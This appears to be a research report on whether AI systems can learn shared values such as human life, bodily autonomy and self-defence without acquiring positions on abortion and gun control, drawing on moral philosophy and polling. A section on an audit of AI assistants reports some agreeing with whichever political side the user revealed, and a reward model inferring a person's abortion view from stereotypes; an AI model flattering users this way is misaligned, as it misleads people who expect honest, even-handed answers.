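# Learning shared values from human behaviour without the contested political positions tied to them

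## Shared values, contested positions and the two questions about separating them

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in keeping with human intentions and values. Nobody has managed to write those values down as a complete set of rules, so developers mostly use programs that learn patterns from records of what people do and say. Politics complicates this because people who share a value often disagree about what it requires, and the records contain both the agreement and the disagreement.

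Hardly any Americans deny that human life matters or that it matters whether a person controls her own body, but Americans disagree about whether abortion should be legal. Axios' *AI's next fight is over whose values it should hold*, a January 2024 news article, uses the example of a chatbot trained to respect human life and then asked about abortion to support a complaint that AI companies talk about alignment "without acknowledging how deeply contested all human values are". The word "all" is too strong, since the values behind the abortion dispute are widely shared. If those values can be separated from the dispute, a developer might be able to teach a chatbot the values without teaching it a position on abortion.

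### The terms

A shared value is something that nearly everyone in a society counts as a reason for or against an action. The recurring examples in this report are human life, bodily autonomy (a person's control over what happens to her own body), self-defence and public safety. People who share a value need not treat it as decisive. For example, a gun owner who counts public safety as a reason may still oppose every new restriction, because he thinks that other reasons outweigh it or that the restrictions would not make anyone safer.

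A contested position is a stance on a policy or practice over which large parts of a society disagree. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study of how Americans judge AI answers, lists 20 political issues with two opposed positions on each. On abortion, the positions are that it should be legal in all or most cases, or illegal in all or most cases. On firearms, they are stricter gun control, or protection of broad gun rights under the Second Amendment to the US Constitution.

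Between the value and the position lie at least two kinds of judgement. A trade-off weight is how much one value counts against another when an agent cannot fully serve both. One of the survey questions that the same study collected on firearms asks whether it is more important "to protect gun rights or control gun violence". That question names no law at all. It asks for a weight, and a pollster who uses it to sort people into camps is betting that the weight predicts the policy. A scope judgement is a judgement about what a value covers, such as whether a fetus falls under the value of human life. Two people could give life and autonomy identical weights and still part ways over abortion because they draw the scope of "human life" differently. (Beliefs about facts and about the proper business of the law go into a position as well.)

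Behavioural data are records of what people do, choose, write or rate that a developer uses to train or inform a learner. Examples include the route a driver takes, a forum post about gun laws and a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer.

Lawyers are familiar with the gap between values and positions. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people accept a principle but have not agreed on what it entails in particular cases. For example, people who agree that murder is wrong disagree about abortion, and people who favour racial equality disagree about affirmative action. Someone outside the agreement has to settle what the principle entails later, often when applying it. Sunstein's example is the regulatory agency, where officials decide how wide a margin to set after legislators have agreed that rules should leave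 "a margin of safety". A chatbot that has learned to respect human life is in much the same situation as those officials when asked about abortion.

Sunstein was mainly interested in a different pattern, in which people agree on the outcome of a case but not on the reasons for it. Some want to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, some for ecological stability, and some because an obscure species might yield a medicine. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn values from behaviour, because behaviour consists of particular cases. Almost everyone condemns murder for money and would pull a child out of the road, however they would justify it. A learner can therefore draw on agreement about many concrete cases as well as about abstract principles. Positions are contested where the agreed principles do not settle a case and the agreed cases are not similar enough to settle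 it either.

### Two questions

One question is whether a learner can acquire the values without the positions, for example whether, after training, it counts human life and bodily autonomy as reasons without leaning to either side on whether abortion should be legal. The other question is whether anyone can tell value content from position content, either in the training data or in a model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers that carry information through the model from input to answer.

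Answering one question does not settle the other. A developer might give a learner equal amounts of argument from both sides of the abortion debate and find that the leanings cancel, yet still be unable to identify which sentences, or which parts of the model, carry the values. Conversely, a developer might separate the values from the positions perfectly and still fail to keep the learner from acquiring a position, because the learner works one out from the values alone.

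A worked example in *EVALUESTEER* (2025) illustrates that last possibility. *EVALUESTEER* tests whether reward models, which score candidate answers according to what people would prefer, can adapt to a particular person's values. In the example, a model receives a description of a person's general outlook and must pick which of two answers about abortion that person would prefer. The person wants children to learn religious faith at home, belongs to no religious organisation, puts freedom above equality, and agrees that homosexual couples make equally good parents. None of these items mentions abortion. The model wrote that the preference for freedom could favour the answer based on liberty and autonomy, but it chose the answer based on the sanctity of life, citing the person's "traditional and religious elements".

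The guess may or may not suit that person, but the model reached it by inferring a position from values, using what it had already learned about which values tend to accompany which positions. Such a link between values and positions, in data or in a model, is an entanglement, meaning that acquiring or changing a value also changes a contested position, or the reverse.

Shared values are hard to sort from contested positions because everyday political phrases can express both. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) includes a guide for labelling phrases as left, right or neutral by the standards of contemporary American politics. It labels "abortion" neutral, "abortion rights" left, and both "gun rights" and "parental rights" right. Under the guide's rule, a phrase leans to a side if it uses a "position, value, slogan, policy, or framing" that people generally associate with that side. This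 rule is sensible for spotting slant, but it would work badly for separating values from positions because it treats them alike. Many parents on the left also value having a say over their child's upbringing, yet a filter built on the guide would treat "parental rights" as partisan. Bodily autonomy and self-defence have the same problem, because nearly everyone values them but one side also uses each phrase as a slogan.

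### No position, an unstated position, several positions

If a user asks a chatbot whether abortion should be legal and it gives no verdict, the model may or may not have a position.

A model has a position on a question if its training has left it with a consistent tilt towards one side, which shows in its answers or choices whenever nothing else decides them. Lacking a position is different from reticence, which means having one but not stating it. Under the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, for example, they should generally avoid offering unsolicited political opinions. A model can also set out several positions fairly, whether or not it has a tilt of its own.

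*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) formally defines several such ways of answering. In these definitions, M(x) is the set of outputs that a system M gives to an input x.

- Refusal is M(x) = ∅, no answer at all.
- Avoidance is dist(M(x), {y*}) > k, where y* is the response the user wanted and k is a threshold: the system gives a related reply that lies far enough from the one requested. Asked what share of the budget should go to schools, it replies that schools serve students between the ages of 5 and 18.
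- Reasonable pluralism is M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ}, a list of the m reasonable viewpoints.

These formulas include only a model's outputs, so a model with a strong internal tilt on abortion could satisfy any of them as well as a model with none. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* also sets a standard for outputs, which is that people on both sides approve of an answer to a similar degree.

Fisher and colleagues call these techniques approximations because they think true neutrality is impossible. They argue that a moderate view is itself a political view, that silence helps whichever side is already stronger, and that someone must decide which viewpoints count as reasonable. These are good arguments about the effects of speaking or staying silent, but they do not show that training must leave a learner with a political bias. Fisher and colleagues support that claim with a separate, technical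 argument. They point out that the people and texts that supply training data are biased, and that because language models' answers are partly random, even a model that was neutral on average could favour one side in a given reply. That seems right, and it is a reason to treat "no position" as a matter of degree.

Some evidence suggests that models have political leanings. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) quotes a 2025 finding by Mazeika and colleagues that language models exhibit "coherent and biased preferences over which policies they would like implemented". If this holds for a model that declines to discuss abortion, then it has a position on abortion but doesn't state it.

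*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) best illustrates how much outward conduct can vary. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six AI assistants, in which a scripted user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a question, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda recorded whether the assistant took a position separately from which position it took, and counted a reply that took no side as a refusal. On abortion, Google's Gemma refused everyone, while OpenAI's GPT agreed with users on both sides. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost nobody else, and xAI's Grok agreed only with conservatives. Timoneda concludes that political restraint is "a policy, not a missing capacity", because all six assistants sided with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

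The pizza result shows that these systems can give an opinion when nothing is at stake. It is weaker evidence that Gemma has a view on abortion that it doesn't state, because a system that can take sides in general may still lean neither way on this question. GPT agrees with supporters of legal abortion in one conversation and with opponents in the next, so the positions it states don't reveal one of its own. A tester therefore can't infer a system's position from a single conversation, whether the system takes a side or declines to.

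### Two kinds of learner

The research on these questions deals with two rather different sorts of machine.

The older sort does reward inference, which means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from its choices. In ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the program searches for the behaviour that scores highest. Inverse reinforcement learning, the main family of reward inference methods, runs this backwards: the program observes the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. If a driver slows down outside a school every morning with nothing in the road, the program may infer that she gives weight to children's safety as well as to arriving on time. A common form of the function is

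R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where each φ measures how well an outcome serves one consideration and each w says how much that consideration counts. In this form the trade-off weights are in plain view, as part of what the program estimates.

The method is attractive because people leave most of their values unsaid when they give instructions. *How AI Systems Think About Education* repeats a stock example in which a machine told to make dinner finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat. A machine that had watched the family for a month would presumably have learned not to do this.

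Language models are the other sort of learner. Training begins with a base model, which learns only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in large collections of text. Timoneda explains that a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with a similar question about Germany, because lists of questions are common in text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It first learns from example answers, and researchers have succeeded with surprisingly few, using about 13,000 pairs of prompts and answers in one case and only 1,000 in another. It then learns from comparisons between answers. In one standard procedure, people rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, a reward model learns to predict their rankings, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Training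 the reward model is a form of reward inference, from rankings instead of actions, so the two sorts of learner overlap more than their histories suggest.

A model can pick up both shared values and contested positions in either pretraining or post-training. The text used to train a base model includes people agreeing that life is precious and people arguing about abortion. In post-training, raters apply a developer's guidelines along with their own judgement. Writing those guidelines means deciding which questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion, as Timoneda points out, and developers have no neutral list to copy that decision from.

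### Contested where, and when

Timoneda's experiment uses two contested political topics, abortion and Catalan independence. The choice is a reminder that people in one country can be fiercely divided over a question on which most of the world has no opinion. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has indicated that the company would be open to adjusting its answers for different users or countries.

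Whether a position is shared or contested can also change over time. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) tracks American opinion on marriage between Black and White people over 63 years. Approval rose from 4 percent in 1958 to 20 percent in 1968. The question was still highly contested in 1978, when 36 percent approved and 54 percent disapproved. A majority approved for the first time in 1997, at 64 percent, and approval reached 94 percent by 2021. Approval also varied by region. In 1991, it was 60 percent in the West and 33 percent in the South, but that gap has since nearly closed.

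By the definition above, interracial marriage was not a contested question in 1958, because nearly everyone opposed it. A learner that adopted whatever almost all Americans endorsed that year, and left out whatever divided them, would have learned opposition to interracial marriage along with respect for human life. Agreement shows that a society is undivided on a question but does not guarantee that it is right. Agreement also changes over time, so a developer who wants to leave out contested positions has to choose a population and a year before sorting anything, and has to repeat the sorting when opinion changes.

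## What lies between a shared value and a position on abortion or firearms

Even within one country and one year, sharing a value does very little to determine people's positions on policy, because they need not treat that value as decisive.

To get from the value to a position, a person has to add some or all of the following:

- a scope judgement, about what the value covers;
- a specification, about what the value requires of people in a particular situation (respect for life might require only that nobody kills, or also that people come to the rescue);
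- a trade-off weight, for when the value competes with another;
- factual beliefs, about what an action or a law would lead to;
- a view of what the state may enforce, since many people think some acts wrong and would still not make them crimes.

The weighted sums of reward inference can express most of this. Suppose that a person judges an abortion wrong when

w₁ × s × d > w₂ × a.

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights she puts on human life and on bodily autonomy. The number s, from 0 to 1, is how fully she thinks the value of human life applies to a fetus, and d, also from 0 to 1, is how far she thinks respect for life requires a woman to continue the pregnancy. The variable a is how much control over her body the woman would lose by continuing it.

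Two people who share both values agree only that w₁ and w₂ are above zero. If s, d and a are all 1, someone with weights of 3 and 2 finds the abortion wrong, while someone with weights of 2 and 3 finds it permissible. But someone who keeps the weights at 3 and 2 and halves either s or d also finds it permissible, since 1.5 is less than 2. Factual beliefs about the pregnancy help to set a. The inequality does not include the law.

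### Abortion

In *A Defense of Abortion*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1971) granted, for the sake of argument, her opponents' scope judgement that the fetus is a person from conception. She did not believe that a newly fertilised egg is a person, any more than an acorn is an oak tree. Opponents then usually argue that the fetus, like every person, has a right to life. They accept, as everyone would, that decisions about the woman's body are hers by right, but they conclude that nobody may perform an abortion because the right to life is stronger.

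This looks like an argument about weights. Thomson tested it on an invented case in which a woman wakes up in a hospital bed, attached to a famous violinist with a fatal kidney ailment. A society of music lovers has kidnapped her because she alone has the right blood type, and he will die unless he can use her kidneys for nine months. Staying would be a great kindness, but Thomson thinks it outrageous to claim that she must stay, particularly if the nine months became nine years. Yet the violinist is a person, and his right to life is as strong as anyone's.

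Thomson argues that a right to life does not include a right to use someone else's body, even when one needs it to survive. In her example, a patient who could be saved only by the touch of Henry Fonda's hand has no right to have him fly in from the West Coast to provide it. One might redefine the right to life as a right not to be killed unjustly, but opponents of abortion would then have to show that abortion is unjust killing, and proving that the fetus is a person would not be enough. Thomson keeps the scope and weight that her opponents give the right and changes only its specification.

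Thomson found similar gaps in the stricter view that abortion is wrong even to save the woman's life. If woman and fetus have an equal right to life, that right alone gives no reason to favour the fetus. The stricter view therefore needs another premise, for example that directly killing an innocent person is always impermissible, or that the duty not to kill is more stringent than the duty to keep someone from dying. Thomson pointed out that neither claim is part of the right to life, and she rejected both.

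The most serious difficulty for Thomson's comparison is that the kidnapped woman did nothing to make the violinist depend on her. A woman who has sex voluntarily, knowing that she may become pregnant, is partly responsible for the fetus's existence. Thomson replied that such responsibility doesn't always create a right. A burglar who climbs in through an open window has no right to stay just because the householder opened it. She also imagined seeds that drift through the air and grow into people if they take root in a carpet. A seed that gets in through a defective window screen has no right to use the house, even though the owner could have kept the windows sealed. She conceded that the argument from responsibility might show that some abortions are unjust, but left open which ones. Her more general claim, that nobody has a special responsibility for a child without having assumed it, is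 harder to accept, because many people think that parents have duties they never agreed to. That disagreement is about what respect for life requires of parents, and both sides may value life equally.

Thomson's argument also does not lead to a single position on abortion. She thought it would be indecent to refuse to continue a pregnancy that lasted an hour and did no harm, even after rape, or to seek an abortion in the seventh month to avoid postponing a trip abroad. She also held that the right to detach a fetus does not include a right to have it killed if it survives.

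In *Why Abortion is Immoral*, Don Marquis (1989) argued that the two sides had reached a standoff because one side's principle was too broad and the other's too narrow. "It is wrong to take a human life" covers a fetus, but it also seems to protect a culture of living human cancer cells. "It is wrong to kill persons" excludes the fetus, but it also excludes infants if being a person requires reason or self-awareness. Facts about fetuses can support either side only if a principle connects those facts to the wrongness of killing.

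Marquis looked for that principle in a case that nobody disputes, the killing of an ordinary adult. He argued that such a killing is wrong mainly because it deprives the victim of a future and the experiences, projects and enjoyments it would have contained. He concluded that the same reason applies to a typical fetus, because it has a similar future, whether or not it is a person.

Other explanations fit the undisputed case equally well. Perhaps killing is wrong because it frustrates the victim's desire to go on living, or because it breaks off experiences and activities already under way. A fetus has no such desire and no activities to break off, so on the simple versions of these accounts abortion is not wrong for the reason that murder is. Marquis answered that it is wrong to kill people who are asleep or suicidal, whatever they desire at the time. He also argued that the wrongness of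 killing a patient depends on whether the life ahead of her is good or intolerable, not on her past. These are good objections to the simple versions, but a learner couldn't reach them from agreement about murder alone, because all three accounts condemn the murder of an ordinary adult. It would need further cases that distinguish the accounts, and some of those are contested themselves. For example, Marquis counts it in favour of his theory that it need not condemn euthanasia for a patient who faces only pain and wants to die, but someone who believes in the sanctity of life would count that against it.

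Marquis claimed only a strong presumption against abortion. Compelling reasons could defeat it, but he expected such cases to be rare, because almost no loss is as great as the loss of a life. He also acknowledged assuming, without argument, that the permissibility of abortion depends on whether a fetus is the sort of being whose life it is seriously wrong to end. Thomson had attacked this assumption. Her violinist has a valuable future too, so a reader can accept Marquis's whole account of why killing is wrong and still think that the woman may detach herself.

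The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that most people's views on abortion rest on a belief that human life is sacred, not on whether a fetus is a person. In his account, nearly everyone, liberal or conservative, believes that once a human life has begun, its premature end is bad in itself, whether or not it violates anybody's rights. Dworkin proposed that people judge how bad it is by the investment wasted rather than the years lost. If they went by years lost, they would think an early abortion worse than a late one and an infant's death worse than an adolescent's, and hardly anyone does. Part of the investment in a life is natural, or divine for those who see God's work in it, and begins with biological creation. The rest is human investment by parents, other people and eventually the person herself.

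On this account, both sides recognise the natural and the human investment in a life, but they rank them differently. They would disagree, for example, about a fetus so deformed that the child would live briefly and in a very limited way. For someone who puts the natural investment first, immediate death is the worst outcome, since even a short life would redeem something of the miracle. For someone who puts the human investment first, birth is worse, because it adds the wasted hopes and efforts of the child and everyone around it. Both people appeal to the sanctity of life without mentioning autonomy.

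Dworkin's main evidence is the exceptions people make. Most opponents of abortion would allow it to save the woman's life, and moderate opponents would also allow it after rape. These exceptions would be hard to defend if the fetus were a person with a right to life, because a doctor may not kill one innocent person to save another, and a fetus is not to blame for a rape. They make more sense if the natural investment usually, but not always, outweighs the human one. Rape devastates what a woman has made of her own life, and forcing her to bear the child would add to the damage.

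If this is right, the value "human life" already includes a disputed weighting of life's natural and human parts. A developer could list life and autonomy as two values, leave the balance between them open, and still have settled that weighting, perhaps without noticing. Dworkin adds that nobody can compose a general theory that would give the right decision in every case, and that people discover what they think about abortion while deciding. Some people may therefore have no settled weighting for a learner to find.

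Many opponents of abortion would say that Dworkin misdescribes them and that they do think a fetus is a person. The philosopher Frances Kamm, reviewing the book, objected that he had no right to assume people's attitudes are consistent. Kate Greasley, in *Prenatal Personhood and Life's Intrinsic Value*, thinks this objection may be unfair, since Dworkin could be offering the exceptions merely as evidence. But she finds the evidence weak. Campaigners who regard abortion as murder have tactical reasons to accept exceptions they dislike, and other people have not thought the matter through. Some may believe the fetus is a person and also suspect, along Thomson's lines, that abortion is a justified refusal of aid.

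Greasley also points out that in 2011 alone, legislators in 14 American states introduced 26 measures to recognise personhood before birth. Supporters pressed on even though such measures would probably have outlawed fertility treatments that involve the loss of embryos. That is difficult to read as mere emphasis. Her case is convincing for committed campaigners but less so for the many people who oppose abortion and sincerely accept exceptions, whom Dworkin may have described well. People who want the same law may therefore differ over scope, specification and weight, so a person's position is a poor guide to how she reached it.

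*Life's Dominion* also drew an objection to its claim that the two sides share something substantial. *Abortion, value and the sanctity of life* (1997) accepts that both agree life has intrinsic value, but only in a very thin sense, and argues that the agreement disappears under any plausible attempt to specify what that means. This is a problem for anyone who wants to teach a machine shared values. Almost everyone will endorse "life" as a value, but each detail that makes it more useful for deciding a case is likely to lose some of that support.

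Someone who has decided that abortion is wrong must still decide what the state may enforce. Dworkin argued that convictions about the sanctity of life are essentially religious, so a state that tolerates different religions should leave the decision to the woman. As Greasley argues, this does not avoid the dispute over personhood. Some people believe that abortion is the killing of children, which nobody thinks the state should tolerate as a matter of private conviction.

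Dworkin went further, claiming that anyone who believes a fetus has a right to life must, to be consistent, accept that the government may use criminal law to protect that right. *A Womb with a View*, The New Republic's review of the book, questions this step because someone can view the fetus as a person without concluding that the law must always punish abortion as murder. The reviewer's doubt is reasonable, since the law already leaves many duties unenforced. Thomson noted in 1971 that no American state required a man even to telephone the police to save a stranger's life, while most compelled women to do far more for a fetus. She added that this does not settle the matter, since one might reply that the law should require more of bystanders.

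### Firearms

Self-defence, the value at the centre of the firearms dispute, is also part of the abortion debate. Thomson imagined a woman trapped in a tiny house with a rapidly growing child who will soon crush her against the wall. Thomson thought the woman may attack the child to save her own life, even though the child is innocent. She also thought the right has drastic limits, and that it does not permit anyone to torture another person to death, even to save their own life. Nearly everyone accepts a right to self-defence, but they have not agreed on which threats it covers or what it allows.

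A commentary in Public Discourse argues from this value to gun ownership. On its account, the right to life entails a right to defend oneself, and therefore a right to a reasonable means of defence. Firearms are such a means, so there is a strong moral presumption in favour of letting people own them. The argument depends heavily on the word "reasonable". Whether a weapon is a reasonable means depends partly on how often it stops an attack and how often it hurts the wrong person, and nobody can infer either from the right to life.

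The philosopher Michael Huemer (2003), in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?*, defends a prima facie right to own firearms, one that holds unless something sufficiently serious overrides it. He bases this right on the role guns play in the lives of enthusiasts and on their use in self-defence. He makes the factual claim that people have greatly exaggerated the harms of private ownership, which are probably considerably smaller than the benefits. He also makes a separate claim about how to weigh the two, arguing that the harms would have to be at least several times greater than the benefits to justify prohibition.

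Someone who simply compares consequences will favour a ban on private gun ownership when its harms exceed its benefits. Huemer will accept a ban only when the harms are at least several times the benefits. If the harms were twice the benefits, the two would disagree about the ban even if they agreed on every fact. If the harms were smaller than the benefits, as Huemer believes, neither would want a ban, and if the harms were far greater than the benefits, both might. Evidence can therefore settle the argument at either extreme, but not in the wide range between.

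A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre argues that opponents of gun ownership must prove both that guns do more harm than good and that the difference is big enough to override a right. Not all writers on guns accept the second burden. PhilPapers' *Gun Control*, an overview of the philosophical literature, describes some who argue for or against gun control from its harms and benefits, and others who think that rights override such arguments, borrowing Dworkin's idea of rights as "trumps".

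In *Handguns, Philosophers, and the Right to Self-Defense*, Nicholas Dixon argues that the right to self-defence provides no sound reason against a handgun ban beyond the familiar arguments about consequences, which he says the evidence refutes. In the notation above, he rejects the extra weight by setting k at 1 and believes that H is greater than B, a position he can hold without denying that self-defence matters.

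Dixon and another philosopher, Jeff McMahan, also use gun owners' own values to argue for a ban. They argue that people have a right to be free from gun violence, which counts against the right of self-defence, and that a ban would not violate the right of self-defence because it would make everyone safer overall. Huemer (2019), in *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints*, defends his argument against both objections. Both sides now appeal to safety, and each claims that its policy is compatible with self-defence.

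Part of the disagreement is about what the right to self-defence entitles a person to. *Friday Philosophy*, a column from the libertarian Mises Institute, reports the philosopher Hunt's reply to McMahan. Hunt argues that if a person loses any claim to defend herself once some agency has made her safe, she never had a right of self-defence. This objection would apply even if a ban worked perfectly. The column also makes a separate, factual objection that a total ban would not make everyone safe.

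Hunt is probably right about what people ordinarily mean by the phrase, though McMahan could answer that people want to defend themselves because they don't want to be hurt. Everyday cases won't settle the disagreement, because a woman who fights off an attacker both exercises her freedom to defend herself and makes herself safer, and people who approve may value either one. A learner that had seen only such cases would learn that self-defence is a shared value but would have no basis for choosing between Hunt's specification and McMahan's.

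The facts are also in dispute. Supporters of gun rights cite surveys estimating that Americans use guns in self-defence millions of times a year. An article from the Prindle Institute (2018) claims that US data show such uses to be very rare, and argues that most owners keep their guns locked away or in a drawer, so an attacker will usually catch them unprepared. Supporters also argue that, within the United States, places with stricter laws and fewer guns tend to have more crime. Opponents reply that these places differ in other ways that could explain the crime. Another post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre objects that such statistics cannot show what would happen if private citizens in an area went from having guns to not having them, and that at most they show what happens when cooperative people give up their guns and determined criminals keep theirs.

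With so much unsettled, two people can both want fewer deaths, give public safety the same weight and still support opposite gun laws, because one expects a ban to leave fewer attackers armed and the other expects it to leave victims defenceless. Better research could lead them to agree. In abortion, by contrast, agreement about the biology does not settle the central scope judgement, since someone can know everything about the development of an embryo and still have to decide whether it counts as a person.

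But the research would have to address the specific law a person supports. Dixon wants to ban handguns and McMahan wants to ban all guns, but a person who favours "stricter gun control" may only want licences for owners, a national database for tracing weapons, or limits on concealed carrying. A finding about concealed carrying may reveal very little about licences, and evidence against a total ban does not show that any of these milder measures would fail.

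### Which additions a learner can leave open

The table sets the four values against the five additions. The entries are examples, and most of them have no agreed answer.

| Value | Scope | Specification | Weight | Facts | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human life | Does it cover a fetus? | Not killing, or also keeping alive? | Against bodily autonomy | Medical risks; the child's prospects | May the state punish abortion as killing? |
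| Bodily autonomy | Does it cover ending a pregnancy? | Detaching the fetus, or also ensuring its death? | Against the life of the fetus | What the pregnancy would cost the woman | May the state compel bodily support? |
| Self-defence | Does it cover innocent threats? | Being safe, or being free to fight back? | Against risks to other people | How often guns stop attacks | May the state ban an effective weapon? |
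| Public safety | Does it cover a gun owner's suicide? | Fewer deaths overall, or protection for each person? | Against self-defence | What a given law does to violence | May the state restrict people who have harmed nobody? |

A learner can leave the column on law blank unless somebody asks it about the law. For example, it can tell a patient the risks of a procedure without a theory of criminal punishment. It can also leave the weights open if its task is to set out the considerations on each side, but it will usually need weights to give a single verdict. It can hold factual beliefs with degrees of confidence, such as a probability that a licensing law would reduce shootings, and revise them when new evidence comes in.

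Scope is harder to avoid. Suppose a program must score medical outcomes by the number of lives lost. It has to either count a fetus or not, and a programmer who leaves the fetus out because the question is controversial has counted it as zero. Counting it as half a life is no more neutral. In the inequality at the start of this section, setting s to one half changed the verdict on an abortion from wrong to permissible with no change in the weights. If the task allows a third label, such as "disputed", the program can use it and pass the case to a person. If the task allows only yes or no, the program will make a judgement about scope whatever its designers intended.

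A learner can recognise that a case involves the right to life, and could describe the woman and the violinist accurately, without deciding what the right requires. To say whether she violates his right by detaching herself, the learner needs a specification of the right that answers Thomson's question.

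## How closely people's values and political positions are tied

Thomson, Marquis and Huemer show how people can share a value and reach opposite positions. Pollsters and psychologists who study how often this happens find that values and positions are correlated, but weakly enough that anyone who guesses a position from a value will often be wrong.

### Abortion

*America's Abortion Quandary* (2022) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 10,441 American adults. Pew asked how well two statements described their views: that the decision to have an abortion should belong solely to the pregnant woman, and that human life begins at conception, so a fetus is a person with rights. Seventy-two percent accepted the first statement at least "somewhat", and 56 percent accepted the second. A third accepted both.

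These statements go well beyond the shared values. The one about the woman gives her sole authority, and the one about the fetus makes a scope judgement and adds a right. Even so, they conflict less than the public debate suggests. Since 72 percent of people accepted one statement and 56 percent accepted the other, at least 28 percent had to accept both, and about 40 percent would have done so if the two answers were unrelated. In fact, a third accepted both, which gives a correlation of about −0.3, where 0 would mean no connection.

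The figures also allow a rough estimate of how well accepting the statement about the fetus predicts a position on abortion. Sixty-one percent of the sample wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases, and a third of those supporters accepted that a fetus is a person with rights. Supporters who accepted the statement were therefore about 20 percent of all adults, while 56 percent of all adults accepted it. So more than one in three people who call a fetus a person with rights still want abortion to be legal in all or most cases. The same arithmetic implies that nearly all opponents of legal abortion accept the statement, so a learner can be fairly confident that any given opponent does. Accepting the statement is a much less reliable sign of opposition. Given only that someone accepts it, the learner should put the chance that she opposes legal abortion at a little under two in three.

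The pattern is stable, although agreeing "somewhat" doesn't take much conviction and some people may have agreed with both statements out of politeness. Pew repeated the question with 8,512 adults in January 2026, replacing "fetus" with "embryo". *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal* (Hartig, Cerda and Kallo, 2026) reports the same 72 and 56 percent, and again a third accepted both. National Catholic Reporter covered another Pew survey, in which 32 percent accepted both.

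People's views on abortion also depend on the case. In 2022, only 19 percent wanted it to be legal without exception, and 8 percent wanted it to be illegal without exception. Forty-four percent thought it should be legal at six weeks of pregnancy, but only 22 percent at 24 weeks, so many people apparently think the fetus's claim grows stronger as pregnancy advances. Opponents make exceptions too, though less readily than Dworkin supposed. Forty-six percent of them would allow abortion when pregnancy threatens the woman's life or health, and another 27 percent said it depends.

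Many people also separate morality from law. Forty-seven percent of Americans told Pew that abortion is morally wrong in most or all cases, but only 22 percent would make it illegal in every case where they think it is immoral. Nearly half said it should be legal in some cases where it is morally wrong.

### Firearms

In the latest Gallup poll, 56 percent of Americans wanted stricter laws on gun sales and 54 percent wanted to ban assault rifles (Brenan, 2026, *Majorities Favor Stricter Gun Laws, Assault Rifle Ban*). According to *Gallup* (2026), a local news report on the poll, 89 percent of Democrats wanted stricter laws, compared with 54 percent of independents and 16 percent of Republicans. This 73-point gap between the parties is wider than the 48-point gap on legal abortion in Pew's 2026 survey. The comparison is rough, because Pew counts independents who lean towards a party with that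 party, which probably makes both parties look more moderate.

Most Americans care about both safety and self-defence, but a learner might conclude that only Democrats value safety and only Republicans value self-defence. In *Gun Policy*, Newport, Neman and Fufunan (2026) reviewed national polls and found that Americans favour stricter gun laws and also favour recognising gun ownership as a constitutional right. They support background checks for all buyers and oppose a ban on handguns.

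When pollsters make people choose between two priorities, the wording seems to affect which one they choose. Newport and colleagues find that more Americans choose reducing gun violence than protecting gun rights. But Burton and Radcliffe (2026), in *Why the assault weapons debate isn’t going anywhere*, cite a 2024 Pew poll in which 51 percent gave priority to protecting Second Amendment rights and 48 percent to controlling gun ownership. Almost everyone wants less gun violence, while controlling ownership is a disputed way to achieve it. A developer who used the two questions interchangeably to measure how much weight people give gun rights would get different weights from much the same public.

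Even on an issue this partisan, some policies have support from both sides. Pew Research Center (2023) found that 89 percent of Democrats and 88 percent of Republicans favoured preventing people with mental illnesses from buying guns. Support for one gun law also doesn't always predict support for another. Burton and Radcliffe point out that in the Gallup poll, young adults were the age group most likely to want stricter gun laws in general but least likely to want an assault rifle ban.

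### Predicting positions from general moral concerns

Pew's statements were specifically about abortion, but psychologists have also tried to predict political positions from much more general concerns. They often use moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgements to intuitive concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, with liberty added in a later version. Human life and public safety fit best under care, and bodily autonomy fits under liberty, but self-defence has no obvious place.

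*Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) reports four studies comparing the two groups. Liberals consistently endorsed care and fairness more than loyalty, authority and purity, while conservatives endorsed all five more equally. The difference appeared when people rated which considerations were relevant to right and wrong, when they judged statements and scenarios, and when they reacted to trade-offs that many people find taboo. It is a difference in emphasis and does not mean that either group lacks any of these concerns.

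*The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* found that people across the political spectrum correctly identified which concerns a typical liberal or conservative cares about more, but exaggerated how much the two groups differ, even when describing their own side. Language models learn partly from people's descriptions of their political allies and opponents, so a model could learn a stronger link between values and politics than actually exists. The reward model that predicted a person's view of abortion from "traditional and religious elements" may have relied on such a stereotype.

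In *Tracing the threads* (2012), Koleva and colleagues tested moral foundations theory on 20 issues from the American culture war, in two studies with 24,739 participants. They report that moral foundations helped to predict people's positions even after accounting for ideology, age, gender, religious attendance and interest in politics. The relevant foundations varied by issue. For abortion, purity was the only foundation that added to the prediction, and conservative ideology and frequent church attendance did so too, according to the summary in *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* (Paruzel-Czachura, Domurat and Nowak, 2023).

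Surprisingly, care scores did not predict views about abortion, even though the standard questionnaire measures care partly by asking whether it can ever be right to kill a human being. The care score averages several questions, so this result doesn't prove that views about killing are irrelevant to views about abortion. But it is hard to reconcile with the popular idea that one side simply cares more about life.

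The questionnaire also mixes political positions into its measure of values, which affects all of this research. One of its items for authority is "Men and women each have different roles to play in society", a contested position, and someone's answer would reveal a good deal about her politics. So part of the correlation between foundations and political views comes from the way researchers measure the foundations. A developer who used the questionnaire to teach a machine values would also teach it some of the positions she meant to leave out.

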